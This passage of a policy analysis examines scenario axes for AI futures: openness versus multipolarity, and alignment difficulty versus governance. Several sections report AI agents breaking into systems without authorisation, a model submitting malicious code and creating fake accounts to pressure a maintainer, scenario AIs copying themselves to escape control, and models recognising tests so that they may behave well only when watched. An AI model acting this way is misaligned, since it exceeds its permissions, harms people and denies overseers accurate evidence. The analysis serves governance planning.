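Open weights also provide an economic route to multipolarity. A start-up that can download a good model doesn't have to pay to train one, and a leading developer competing with free models earns less to spend on its next training run. In Open Frontier, one of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios, most businesses find open models good enough, the valuations of the leading closed developers fall, and American, European and Chinese providers end up in close competition. Some of this pressure is already visible in prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the price of the best open model at 60% of the closed leader's, with only slightly lower performance.

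Multipolarity could also lead to openness. According to Mozilla, the top four models on a widely used index on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A leader has the most to lose by publishing its weights, while a follower can win users that way. A field with many close followers would therefore produce many open models even if those models did nothing to spread power.

### What published weights leave out

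Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running it for millions of people takes a lot of chips. Mozilla compared the best scores available at different levels of hardware. The best score on a single server was ten points below the top score, and the best on a single graphics chip was 23 points below. In a survey of 1,411 developers, the obstacle they named most often was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%. The Government Office for Science puts Nvidia's share of the market for those chips at 92%, which makes that market far more concentrated than the market for models.

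This obstacle is probably not decisive for ordinary business use. Open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, but Mozilla blames poor tooling more than cost. Chips matter more for uses where extra computing keeps improving results, such as AI research or large-scale cyber operations. A small country can therefore hold the same weights as a large technology company and still have far less power.

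Weights also don't include the means to train a successor. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which adds the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included the information about training data required by the standard definition of open source AI. A company with only the weights can adapt a model, but it needs data, methods and money to build the next one. The Government Office for Science expects the largest training runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

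Bostrom's argument therefore applies only partly to current releases, because he assumed that developers would share code and ideas as well. If a publisher stops releasing open models, users keep the ones they have, which fall further behind every month.

A leading developer that publishes nothing can still study everything that open developers publish and add its own private discoveries. Open releases then help the weakest developers but don't necessarily bring anyone closer to the leader.

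Many users can also end up relying on a few suppliers. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, reports that far more developers competed in the open market than in the closed one in 2025, but that users concentrated heavily on a few of them. Mozilla's figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, show a similar concentration by country. Eight of the service's ten most-used models in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies built seven of those eight.

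This kind of dependence is weaker than dependence on a closed developer. When DeepSeek raised its list prices for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, its customers could in principle find another company to host the same weights, which isn't possible with a closed model. But changing hosts doesn't help a user who needs the next model, or who worries about what the developer trained into the current one.

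Finally, openness may provoke a reaction that ends it. *The future of AI*, a scenario set from the Centre for Future Generations, includes a story called Decentralised Mayhem, in which a company called OmniAI releases a powerful open model and a research collective breaks its safeguards within months. A wave of automated hacking follows, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of large models. Small firms then have to buy protection from closed developers, so openness in 2027 leads to a more closed market in 2028. This is fiction, and Washington decided against a ban when it debated one in the summer of 2026, but the mechanism is plausible enough that the department shouldn't assume openness will last.

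### A case for each cell

All four combinations of openness and multipolarity have a coherent case, though two of them need some construction:

| | Multipolar | One dominant actor |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Open Frontier: open and closed models perform about equally well, and providers in several regions compete. | One actor controls most of the world's advanced chips, and everyone else runs published weights on computing rented from it. |
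| Closed | Big AI, from CFG: three American firms are neck and neck, two more are close behind, and all keep their best models closed. | A variant of the Government Office for Science's Take-Off: a US partnership controls the best systems, open releases have stopped, and China has fallen far behind. |

The closed and multipolar cell is the easiest to believe because the current frontier is close to it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete hard while keeping the weights of their best models private, so closed models don't require a single leader. Interconnects counted four substantial closed providers in 2025.

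The number of firms can be a misleading measure of multipolarity, though. In Silicon Blackmail, one of the two endings of Big AI, five companies of comparable power are rumoured to have quietly divided the world market among themselves, and some press the EU for weaker regulation by threatening to withdraw. To the EU, the five look much like one dominant actor.

Take-Off needs the change in the table because the original scenario has a nationalised Chinese programme close behind the American one, which leaves two poles. The original may be more believable, since a government that sees a rival take a dangerous lead has a strong reason to fund its own programme.

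Open Frontier has a similar complication. In that scenario, China is the default supplier of AI outside the United States and Europe, and sets the technical standards there. A British official would call that world multipolar, but an official in a country that runs entirely on Chinese models might call it open with one dominant supplier. The department has to decide whose choices it is describing before it can place a scenario in a cell.

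### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open model, he took the date its weights became public and looked back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched its score on one index:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 days |
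| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 days |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but its lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because no better open model had been released in the meantime. Lags measured on release day therefore understate the usual gap. If each new open leader arrives 64 days behind and remains the best for four months, the average lag is 64 days plus half of four months, or about 125 days.

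That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, an average of four months on a different index. Its earlier estimate was three months. Other tests show longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test more easily, so the longer figure may be more accurate for unfamiliar work.

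The sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up, so the trend is still uncertain. The 17-benchmark analysis found the smallest gap around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure, R1 was further behind than Llama 3.1 had been six months before.

The estimates vary enough to change the department's answer. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, a three-month lag makes the leader about 1.8 times as capable, which the department would call comparable. A lag of eight to ten months makes the leader 4.7 to 6.9 times as capable, which the department would not call comparable. These estimates all leave out models that closed developers haven't released, so the true gaps are probably larger.

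The evidence on who makes open models is clearer. In Lambert's timeline of key open releases, American and French companies made six of the eight from 2023 and 2024. Chinese companies made nine of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, a period that starts with DeepSeek-R1. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, is the best American open model, but Raschka puts it about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

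Those nine releases came from five companies, so the open field looks multipolar by company, though it looks concentrated by country. Chinese developers have also made the whole field less American, which supports a link between openness and multipolarity. But publishing weights did not enable Moonshot to train a strong model. The five companies may have learned from one another's releases, and each also needed a great deal of computing power.

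### Is computing power the common cause?

Openness and multipolarity could go together because both depend on who can get chips. If more developers can get enough chips for large training runs, there will be more contenders and more strong open models, since some contenders will publish their weights to attract users.

Suppose access to computing has an even chance of being broad or narrow. With broad access, strong open models and a multipolar field each have an 80% chance, and with narrow access each has a 30% chance, but neither affects the other. The chance of a multipolar field is then 66% in worlds with strong open models and 41% in worlds without them. A government that saw those figures might require developers to publish their weights, but this would not make a multipolar field more likely.

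The Government Office for Science notes that high hardware costs could concentrate frontier AI among rich companies, but that a chip shortage severe enough to stall progress could let open developers catch up. A shortage might therefore reduce openness if it is moderate but increase it if it is severe.

A new American rule offers a partial test. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American users. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting around existing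 chip controls by using remote computing in third countries.

The rule restricts computing power but not the publication of weights. If computing power is the common cause, Chinese developers should fall behind, the open-weight gap should widen, and the field should become less multipolar.

Those results would not show that openness has no effect of its own. Chinese companies make most of the strong open models and are also the main rivals to the American leaders, so both measures would fall together whether or not one affects the other. Evidence from developers in other countries would be more informative, provided the rule doesn't reduce their own supply of chips. If Chinese releases slow down and a European developer then loses ground, it was probably relying on those releases. If it keeps its place, its own computing power probably matters more.

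Chinese developers might also change how open they are. A company short of chips could publish more, so that foreign hosts run its models on their own hardware for their own customers. The rule presumably allows this. Or the company could publish less and charge for access, to pay for the chips it can still get.

It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out 15 days before the rule took effect, so Raschka's December figures are a baseline. The department should track the time between releases as well as the lag on release day. If new open leaders still arrived 64 days behind but came every eight months instead of every four, the average lag would rise from about 125 days to about 186.

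### When one axis measures both

The Government Office for Science's axis for distribution and model access covers both openness and multipolarity. At the low end, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open ones, and high costs and limited releases restrict public access. At the high end, many companies and countries compete, open and closed models are about equally capable, and frontier systems are affordable for everyone.

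The axis combines the number of leading developers, the strength of open models, and cost. Three features with two outcomes each make eight combinations, and the ends of the axis describe only two. A world with two leading developers, excellent open models and moderate prices has no clear score. If the office scored these features 1, 5 and 3 and averaged them, this world would get a 3, the same as a world that is middling in every respect.

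This is an awkward gap, because the office itself expects a mixed world, with a concentrated frontier and cheap, widely available AI behind it.

Slow Burn and Augmented Growth both have published scores of 3, although they describe different conditions. In Slow Burn, open models have narrowed the gap and price competition makes AI widely affordable. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead, and a computing shortage limits access to the best systems. Transformation Economy scores 1, with two dominant American companies and open models about 18 months behind, although AI is affordable for most uses. Take-Off scores 2, even though one partnership controls the best American systems and notable developers have stopped releasing open weights. The office may have given Take-Off credit for a close Chinese rival or for the public's lag of only six months, but readers can't tell which from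 a single score.

The Centre for Future Generations kept the two questions apart. One of its nine factors is the clear front-runner, and another is whether the public can download the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. All four pairings survived its consistency rules:

| | Clear front-runner | No clear front-runner |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful open weights | 30 combinations | 40 combinations |
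| No powerful open weights | 60 combinations | 80 combinations |

A front-runner appears in three-sevenths of the combinations in each row. Under the rules, open weights therefore have no bearing on whether anyone pulls ahead, although the centre argued that they limit how far one actor can pull ahead. The counts aren't probabilities, but a reader who looked only at the surviving combinations would see no sign of this influence. The centre did at least allow for a world with both a front-runner and powerful open models, which the Government Office for Science can't score cleanly.

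Separate axes can still overlap if the department measures them carelessly. Suppose it calls a world open when the best open model is close to the frontier, and dominated when one developer is far ahead of all others. Unless the leader publishes its own best weights, the best open model comes from a rival, so the leader's margin over its nearest rival can't be larger than its margin over that model. On Raschka's figures, no developer's publicly visible lead could have exceeded 93 days on 3 December. Close open models would then rule out a dominant leader by definition, and one of the four cells would be empty regardless of the evidence.

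The centre avoided this overlap by using a fixed amount of training computation, but a "yes" on its factor is weak evidence that open models are competitive. A leader that trains with 10²⁹ operations could be well over a year ahead of an open model trained with 10²⁷. The factor is a better guide to how much dangerous capability anyone can download.

The department wants to know whether openness spreads power, so it could define openness by what developers do, such as whether most of them publish the weights of their newest models. It could define multipolarity by how many actors have the chips, data and staff to train a frontier model. A dominant actor that publishes its weights but owns most of the chips would then fit in the matrix, and the department could ask its experts how likely that is.

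## Does alignment difficulty change the governance response?

A department worried about safety might instead choose alignment difficulty and the governance response as its axes. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is, as a technical fact, to make AI systems act as intended. The governance response is the rules, agreements and enforcement that states and companies adopt for AI. If hard alignment nearly always led to a strong response, the matrix would lose the cell in which alignment is hard and governments do little, which is probably the cell the department most needs to plan for.

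People disagree about the direction of the link between alignment difficulty and governance, whereas for pace and concentration they mostly disagree about how strong the link is. Hard alignment could cause failures that lead to regulation, or failures that nobody notices. Easy alignment could leave governments with little reason to act. Competition between countries could weaken governance however hard alignment turns out to be.

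### Difficulty and outcome

Scenario writers often use an axis called "safety" or "security" in place of alignment difficulty. At the low end of the Government Office for Science's security axis, AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and malicious use is severe and widespread. At the high end, systems act as intended and people can understand their reasoning. This axis describes outcomes by 2030, which depend on alignment difficulty but also on how much developers invest in safety, what governments require of them, and how many criminals get hold of capable models.

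The security axis therefore overlaps with governance. In Augmented Growth, the office's most cooperative scenario, shared international standards help to keep systems safe, so cooperation raises the security score whether alignment is hard or easy. The two scores tend to rise together across the office's five scenarios. Part of the overlap comes from how security is defined. In Augmented Growth, "appropriate assurances" around the deployment of AI count towards security. If an international standard required those assurances, it would raise both scores.

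An outcome axis can also make good governance look useless. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and governments respond strongly in 90% of the hard worlds and 10% of the easy ones. Suppose also that these are the chances of ending up with safe systems:

| | Strong response | Weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Hard alignment | 60% | 20% |
| Easy alignment | 95% | 80% |

A strong response makes safety more likely whether alignment is hard or easy. Yet systems are safe in only 63.5% of the worlds with a strong response (0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 95%), against 74% of the worlds with a weak one (0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 80%), because most strong responses happen where alignment was already hard. A department that built a matrix of safety and governance would find that systems are safe slightly less often under strong regulation, and might wrongly conclude that regulation makes them less safe.

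The difficulty of alignment depends on how developers build AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the full stories behind the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. In one ending, Unstable Pause, alignment becomes harder because new systems stop reasoning in readable text, and researchers lose their main way of inspecting them. The department could account for this by asking how hard it is to align systems built with the methods of a particular year.

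### How difficulty might reach governments

Hard alignment can lead to regulation through visible failures only if several things happen in turn. Systems must misbehave despite their developers' efforts, somebody must notice, and the news must become public. Officials must then conclude that the problem is the technology rather than one careless company. They also need the power to act and some idea of what to require.

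Diplomacy, another of the centre's scenarios, follows this route. In 2026 a developer publishes research on one of its models, which nearly copied itself to an outside server. The findings alarm specialists but are too technical to hold policymakers' attention. Late in 2027 an AI agent called Nova escapes. It copies itself to rented servers and collects about $140,000, mainly through phishing and thefts from crypto wallets, before its developer and the US military shut it down. Within weeks, AI safety tops diplomatic agendas, and governments agree to pool money for alignment research.

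Augmented Growth makes the same claim more briefly. Earlier accidents and misuse have led to both better safety techniques and international cooperation, although countries only partially comply with the new standards.

Neither story is evidence that the route works. Özcan and colleagues list "A crisis sparks international cooperation" among Diplomacy's starting assumptions, so the story illustrates the link but does not test it.

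Hard alignment could instead produce systems that hide their faults. In the Government Office for Science's Take-Off, the leading system picks up goals during training that its operators don't know about. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, much as Nova did. But the incidents look isolated, the fixes seem to work, and the system's reasoning is too opaque to check. The United States is also in an arms race with China, so officials have a strong motive to accept the reassuring explanation. Take-Off and Diplomacy contain nearly the same event but differ in whether outsiders can see it. In Diplomacy, Nova's scams leave traces on the public internet, where a non-profit group finds them.

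Competition can block a governance response even when everyone can see the alignment failures. In the British office's Open Frontier scenario, rogue AI systems gather resources and evade shutdown, but the world remains split between American and Chinese spheres of influence, with little cooperation. In the centre's Arms Race scenario, both powers sideline safety. China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, but the United States refuses because neither side could verify the other's compliance. Reliable verification might have led the United States to accept, even if alignment were just as difficult.

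Easy alignment could remove the pressure to govern. The nearest published case is the Transformation Economy scenario, in which technical research keeps most systems working as intended and countries barely cooperate. It supports the idea only weakly, because the office attributes the lack of cooperation to AI being concentrated in a few countries, not to complacency.

Easy alignment might also help governance. In Licensed Utopia, the other ending of Diplomacy, a treaty requires companies to use standard alignment techniques if they want a licence for advanced AI. Governments sign it only after researchers have found techniques that work. Regulators can't require such techniques until they exist, though they can still ban or delay the technology.

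### Two differences that set the direction

Most of these routes pass through incidents, so a small formula can combine them. Let v be the chance of a serious failure that becomes public, r the chance of a strong response after one, and b the chance of a strong response without one. Then

P(strong response) = v × r + (1 − v) × b.

If difficulty matters only because it changes v, the effect of hard alignment on the chance of a strong response is

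(v_hard − v_easy) × (r − b).

The sign depends on two differences. One is whether hard alignment makes public failures more common. The other is whether governments respond more after a failure than they would have anyway. With invented figures:

| | v if hard | v if easy | r | b | Strong response if hard | Strong response if easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are visible | 80% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 52% | 32% |
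| Failures stay hidden | 20% | 30% | 60% | 20% | 28% | 32% |
| Competition blocks a response | 80% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 28% | 23% |

The claim that visible failures bring regulation and the claim that easy alignment leads to complacency are the same claim. Both are true only if failures are more common when alignment is hard and governments act mainly after failures.

Competition weakens the link between alignment difficulty and the governance response but doesn't by itself reverse it. For the link to reverse, incidents would have to make governments less willing to regulate. That could happen, because an AI system that breaks into a company's network has also shown that it could be useful as a weapon. In Arms Race, the American government starts a secret national AI project partly because a model has found unknown flaws in widely used software.

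Every cell in the three rows has a probability of at least 0.11. Based on these figures, the department would have no reason to drop any cell, whichever route it believed in.

### Laws and incidents up to December 2026

Some American states regulated before the best-known failures. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor of Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, but the legislature normally finishes its main session in May, so the incidents of that summer probably came too late to shape it. Test results and expert warnings may have influenced all three laws. In the formula, b is clearly above zero, which weakens the link between incidents and governance.

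Two incidents of the kind described in Diplomacy occurred in July 2026. Agents from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

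The Hugging Face breach had renewed calls for regulation by 22 July, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment*. By September, senators from both parties were demanding information from OpenAI, ABC News reported in *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Toh (2026) urged the government to examine the failures with a view to regulation in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*.

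The OpenAI hack prompted both a demand for regulation and the standard argument against it. On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where its chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested making developers pay for any damage their systems cause. But senators split over whether slowing AI would hand China the lead (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

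AISI changed its own practices faster than any legislature could. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It had resumed most testing by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Competition is a poor explanation for failing to take measures like these, because a testing body can make its own tests safer without a rival's consent.

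### What the Paris Call commits its signers to

The most visible international response came on 9 November 2026, when President Macron hosted a meeting that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). It names model misalignment and loss of control among the risks. Developers commit to:

- disclose what their models can do, their limitations and their known risks;
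- support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk";
- build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

All signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. They commit to less on serious incidents, recognising only the value of better reporting and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

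The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signers of the declaration, including OpenAI and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

It is still a marked change from the Paris summit of February 2025. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes discussion of risk there as "not so much deprioritised as excised", with safety presentations moved to hotels around the city. Britain and the United States declined to sign that summit's agreement. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that Britain objected that it was too vague and neglected national security, while the American vice-president warned against over-regulation. Britain is on the Dutch list of signers in 2026, but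 the United States did not sign either time.

The change fits the view that visible failures bring governance. Macron said people had already seen the risks. But AI also became far more capable between the two meetings, which could have caused both the incidents and the concern. The American position fits the view that competition prevents a response, although a government that dislikes multilateral agreements in general would have done the same.

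### Lessons from older accidents

Accidents have led to laws in other industries. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about a hundred Americans, and the next year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Political scientists call such a shock a focusing event.

Cases like this are poor evidence for the size of r, because people usually find them by starting from a law and looking back for its cause. Estimating r would require starting from a list of accidents, including the ones that changed nothing. The drug case also differed from the AI incidents of 2026 in that many people died, the cause was plain, and regulators could require safety tests that already existed.

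### When models suspect a test

Governments can respond to hard alignment only if they can tell that it is hard. Tests are becoming a less reliable guide to this because many models now recognise when someone may be testing them. In 96% of cases in one trial, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

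Anthropic examined whether this suspicion affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

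The direction matters because a model that behaves well only under test would make alignment look easy. Suppose the department thinks hard and easy alignment equally likely, and that a model passes its tests 95% of the time if alignment is easy. Suppose also that, if alignment is hard, a model that can't recognise tests passes 30% of the time. A pass then lowers the department's estimate of the chance that alignment is hard from 50% to 24%. If the model can recognise tests and passes 85% of the time when alignment is hard, the estimate falls only to 47%.

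Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such failures as important evidence of misalignment, even though developers could dismiss them as a model playing along with a game. This seems right, since the original incident involved a real person.

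Good results are open to the same doubt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The improvement could come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. Legislators are unlikely to settle this question if two expert teams with access to the transcripts can't.

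Developers' safety arguments share this weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, based partly on its alignment tests. The report also lists as a limitation that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Monitoring models in use could fill part of the gap, but that is getting harder too. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews and warned that the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode without intervention. A follow-up from AISI, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than expected.

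A failure can stay hidden even when the model does nothing to conceal it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. In August it found a fourth, in records from January that its first search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth case could not have influenced any government during the seven months before it was found.

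Governance partly determines how many failures become public. Laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report incidents, so a strictly governed world may have more recorded failures than a lax one where alignment is equally difficult. The numbers of recorded incidents and laws could therefore rise together even if incidents had never caused a law.

### Evidence that would separate the routes

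Recording the time between each failure and its discovery would help to show whether hard alignment stays hidden. AISI published its report within weeks of the incident, whereas Anthropic's January case took seven months. If delays grow as models become more capable, even with thorough searches, the hidden-failure route becomes more likely. Evaluators could also run the same tasks with and without signs that the model is being tested. If the gap in behaviour widened, passing results would become weaker evidence of how hard alignment is.

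Researchers could check whether incidents matter more than test findings by comparing how governments respond to each. In Diplomacy, a paper about a near-escape changes nothing, but a real escape changes a great deal. AISI's December 2026 warning is a natural test finding to follow, along with the proposals from the Senate hearing. If incidents and test findings lead to rules at about the same rate, r and b are close together, and alignment difficulty has little influence on governance through incidents.

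Under the competition route, rules should be weaker where the leading developers are based. The United States and China host most of them, and neither signed the Paris Call. But California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, enacted SB 53 before most other governments had acted. It would be better to follow one government over time and check whether it regulates more when its developers have a comfortable lead than when a rival is close.

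Complacency will be the slowest to test because the test requires a long period without public failures. Even then, such a period could mean that alignment was easy, that regulation worked or that models had learned to hide their faults. Searching old records again with better tools, as Anthropic did, is one of the few ways to check for hidden faults.

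## When is a judged dependence good enough to delete a cell?

Scenario teams have to choose their cells long before they can collect evidence of this kind, so they drop a combination when they judge that its two outcomes don't go together. The Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios are useful for studying such judgements because the office published a score from 1 to 5 for every scenario on every axis.

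### An audit of the 2026 UK set

These are the scores in the headings of the office's narratives. The descriptions of its charts differ slightly.

| | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
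| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The capability axis correlates with distribution at −0.64 and with labour displacement at +0.76, and security correlates with cooperation at +0.69. No scenario scores above 3 for both capability and distribution, so none combines advanced AI with wide access.

None of this is evidence about how AI will develop. Five futures drawn at random from a world where two axes were independent would show a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. The office instead picked its five futures because it found them coherent and different from one another, so the correlations describe its choices.

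Small changes to those choices have large effects on the link between capability and distribution:

| Change to the set | Correlation of capability with distribution |
|---|---|
| None | −0.64 |
| Slow Burn scores 2 for distribution, not 3 | −0.47 |
| Open Frontier scores 3 for capability, not 1 | −0.24 |
| A sixth scenario scores 5 for both | −0.14 |

The first two changes are plausible. The office's annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, although the narrative gives it a 3. Open Frontier's predecessor, AI 'Wild West', scored 3 for capability, and the office lowered the score so that the new version would represent a slowdown.

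Some gaps were also unavoidable with only five scenarios. Six axes form 15 pairs, and each pair has four corners if every score is simply high or low. The smallest set of scenarios that can fill every corner of every pair has six, though some of the six might make poor stories. A corner may therefore be empty only because the office wrote too few scenarios to fill them all.

### Stated links and scored links

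The scores don't even reliably show what the office believes about each pair. In its notes on the axes, the office gives a likely direction for 13 of the 15 pairs, usually with a caveat. The scores follow that direction in eight of them. These are the other five:

| Pair | Direction in the office's notes | Correlation in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Security and displacement | Positive | −0.67 |
| Distribution and adoption | Positive | −0.51 |
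| Distribution and cooperation | Negative | +0.34 |
| Adoption and cooperation | Positive | −0.28 |
| Security and adoption | Positive | −0.04 |

The first row is the most striking because two scenarios contradict the office's reasoning that employers will give secure systems more autonomy, so those systems will replace more workers. Take-Off combines the worst security with the most displacement, and Augmented Growth combines the best security with little displacement.

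The scores also show a correlation of −0.76 between displacement and cooperation. This is as strong as any in the set, but the notes never mention it. A reader could conclude that international cooperation protects jobs, but the office never argued for that.

Part of the mismatch is arithmetic. The office expects AI to spread further through the economy if it is more capable, and also if it is more open and affordable. But it expects access to narrow as capability rises, which puts the three expectations in tension. In the scores, capability correlates with adoption at +0.67 and with distribution at −0.64, so the correlation between distribution and adoption cannot be higher than about +0.14. It could easily be negative, as it is here, even though the office thinks wider access would encourage adoption.

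### A merger that emptied two corners

The 2023 set did include a scenario with advanced AI and wide access, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which also scored only 2 for use. Capability and access had a correlation of +0.22 across the Government Office for Science's original scores.

For the 2026 edition, the office merged Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off, explaining that it overlapped with another scenario. Both earlier scenarios had covered misalignment. The merged scenario kept the 5 for capability but scores 2 for distribution and 4 for adoption. As a result, the set no longer includes advanced AI that anyone can obtain or advanced AI that few people use. The office redefined its axes between editions, so the old and new scores aren't strictly comparable, but both combinations are missing under either definition.

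The overlap was a fair reason to merge two stories about misalignment, but it had no bearing on whether advanced AI could be widely available or little used. If the office had wanted to delete those combinations, it would presumably have had to argue that they were implausible.

It acknowledges that the link it assumes between capability and adoption could fail, which could also mean less displacement. Yet every 2026 scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. A department that tests its plans only against these five scenarios will therefore never test them against high capability with low adoption.

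The notes contain similar doubts about access. Slower progress may let open models catch up, but the office adds that the gap has narrowed even when progress was rapid, which is evidence against treating the link between pace and access as a rule. This evidence is in an annex, while the scenarios themselves pair slow progress with the most open market and a take-off with a closed one.

### Two revisions at the Centre for Future Generations

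The Centre for Future Generations revised two couplings before publication. It had first assumed that a state-backed AI race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict, but outside experts suggested that the rivals might act more cautiously and settle into a long period of polarisation. The centre thought the difference mattered for policy, so it gave the arms-race scenario both endings.

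The centre made the second revision in response to events after experts received the first drafts in September 2024. Over the following months, Chinese developers including DeepSeek and Alibaba released competitive open-weight models, so the centre added an ending to its take-off scenario in which AI development is spread across more developers and countries. This ending is close to the department's crowded sprint. The centre stopped adding material in April 2025, so its assumption that a take-off would be more concentrated lasted about seven months at most.

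None of the centre's four published rules had removed either future. War was not among its nine factors, so the consistency check never tested the story's assumption that a race leads to war. A take-off without a single leader passed the check. Of the 210 combinations the rules allowed, 96 have automated AI research and no clear front-runner. That future disappeared only when the centre grouped the combinations into stories. Readers could not have learned from even a perfect list of rules why either future was absent.

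The choice of experts may also affect which couplings a team questions. The centre consulted 20 people and left out anyone with a direct industry affiliation to limit commercial influence. That precaution is sensible, but it excludes many of the people who know how quickly rivals can copy a leader. The British office's reviewers, by contrast, included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. The centre also added its new take-off ending too late for structured feedback, so that ending received less scrutiny than the rest of the set.

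A restored future can disappear again when someone summarises the set. Wolf (2025), in *Advanced AI Futures*, says the centre's scenarios are based on two variables, the pace of progress and how widely the power to develop AI is distributed. But his summary gives take-off only two outcomes, a "cognitive revolution" and a loss of control, and leaves out the possibility of a dispersed take-off.

### How well people judge dependence

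A team that has to rely on judgement can ask people directly for a correlation. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, ran two experiments comparing six ways of asking people how strongly two quantities are related. Asking for a correlation was the simplest way and gave the most accurate answers. People also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less. With some of the other methods, people gave combinations of answers that were mathematically impossible. Experience with the quantities and training in the method both helped somewhat.

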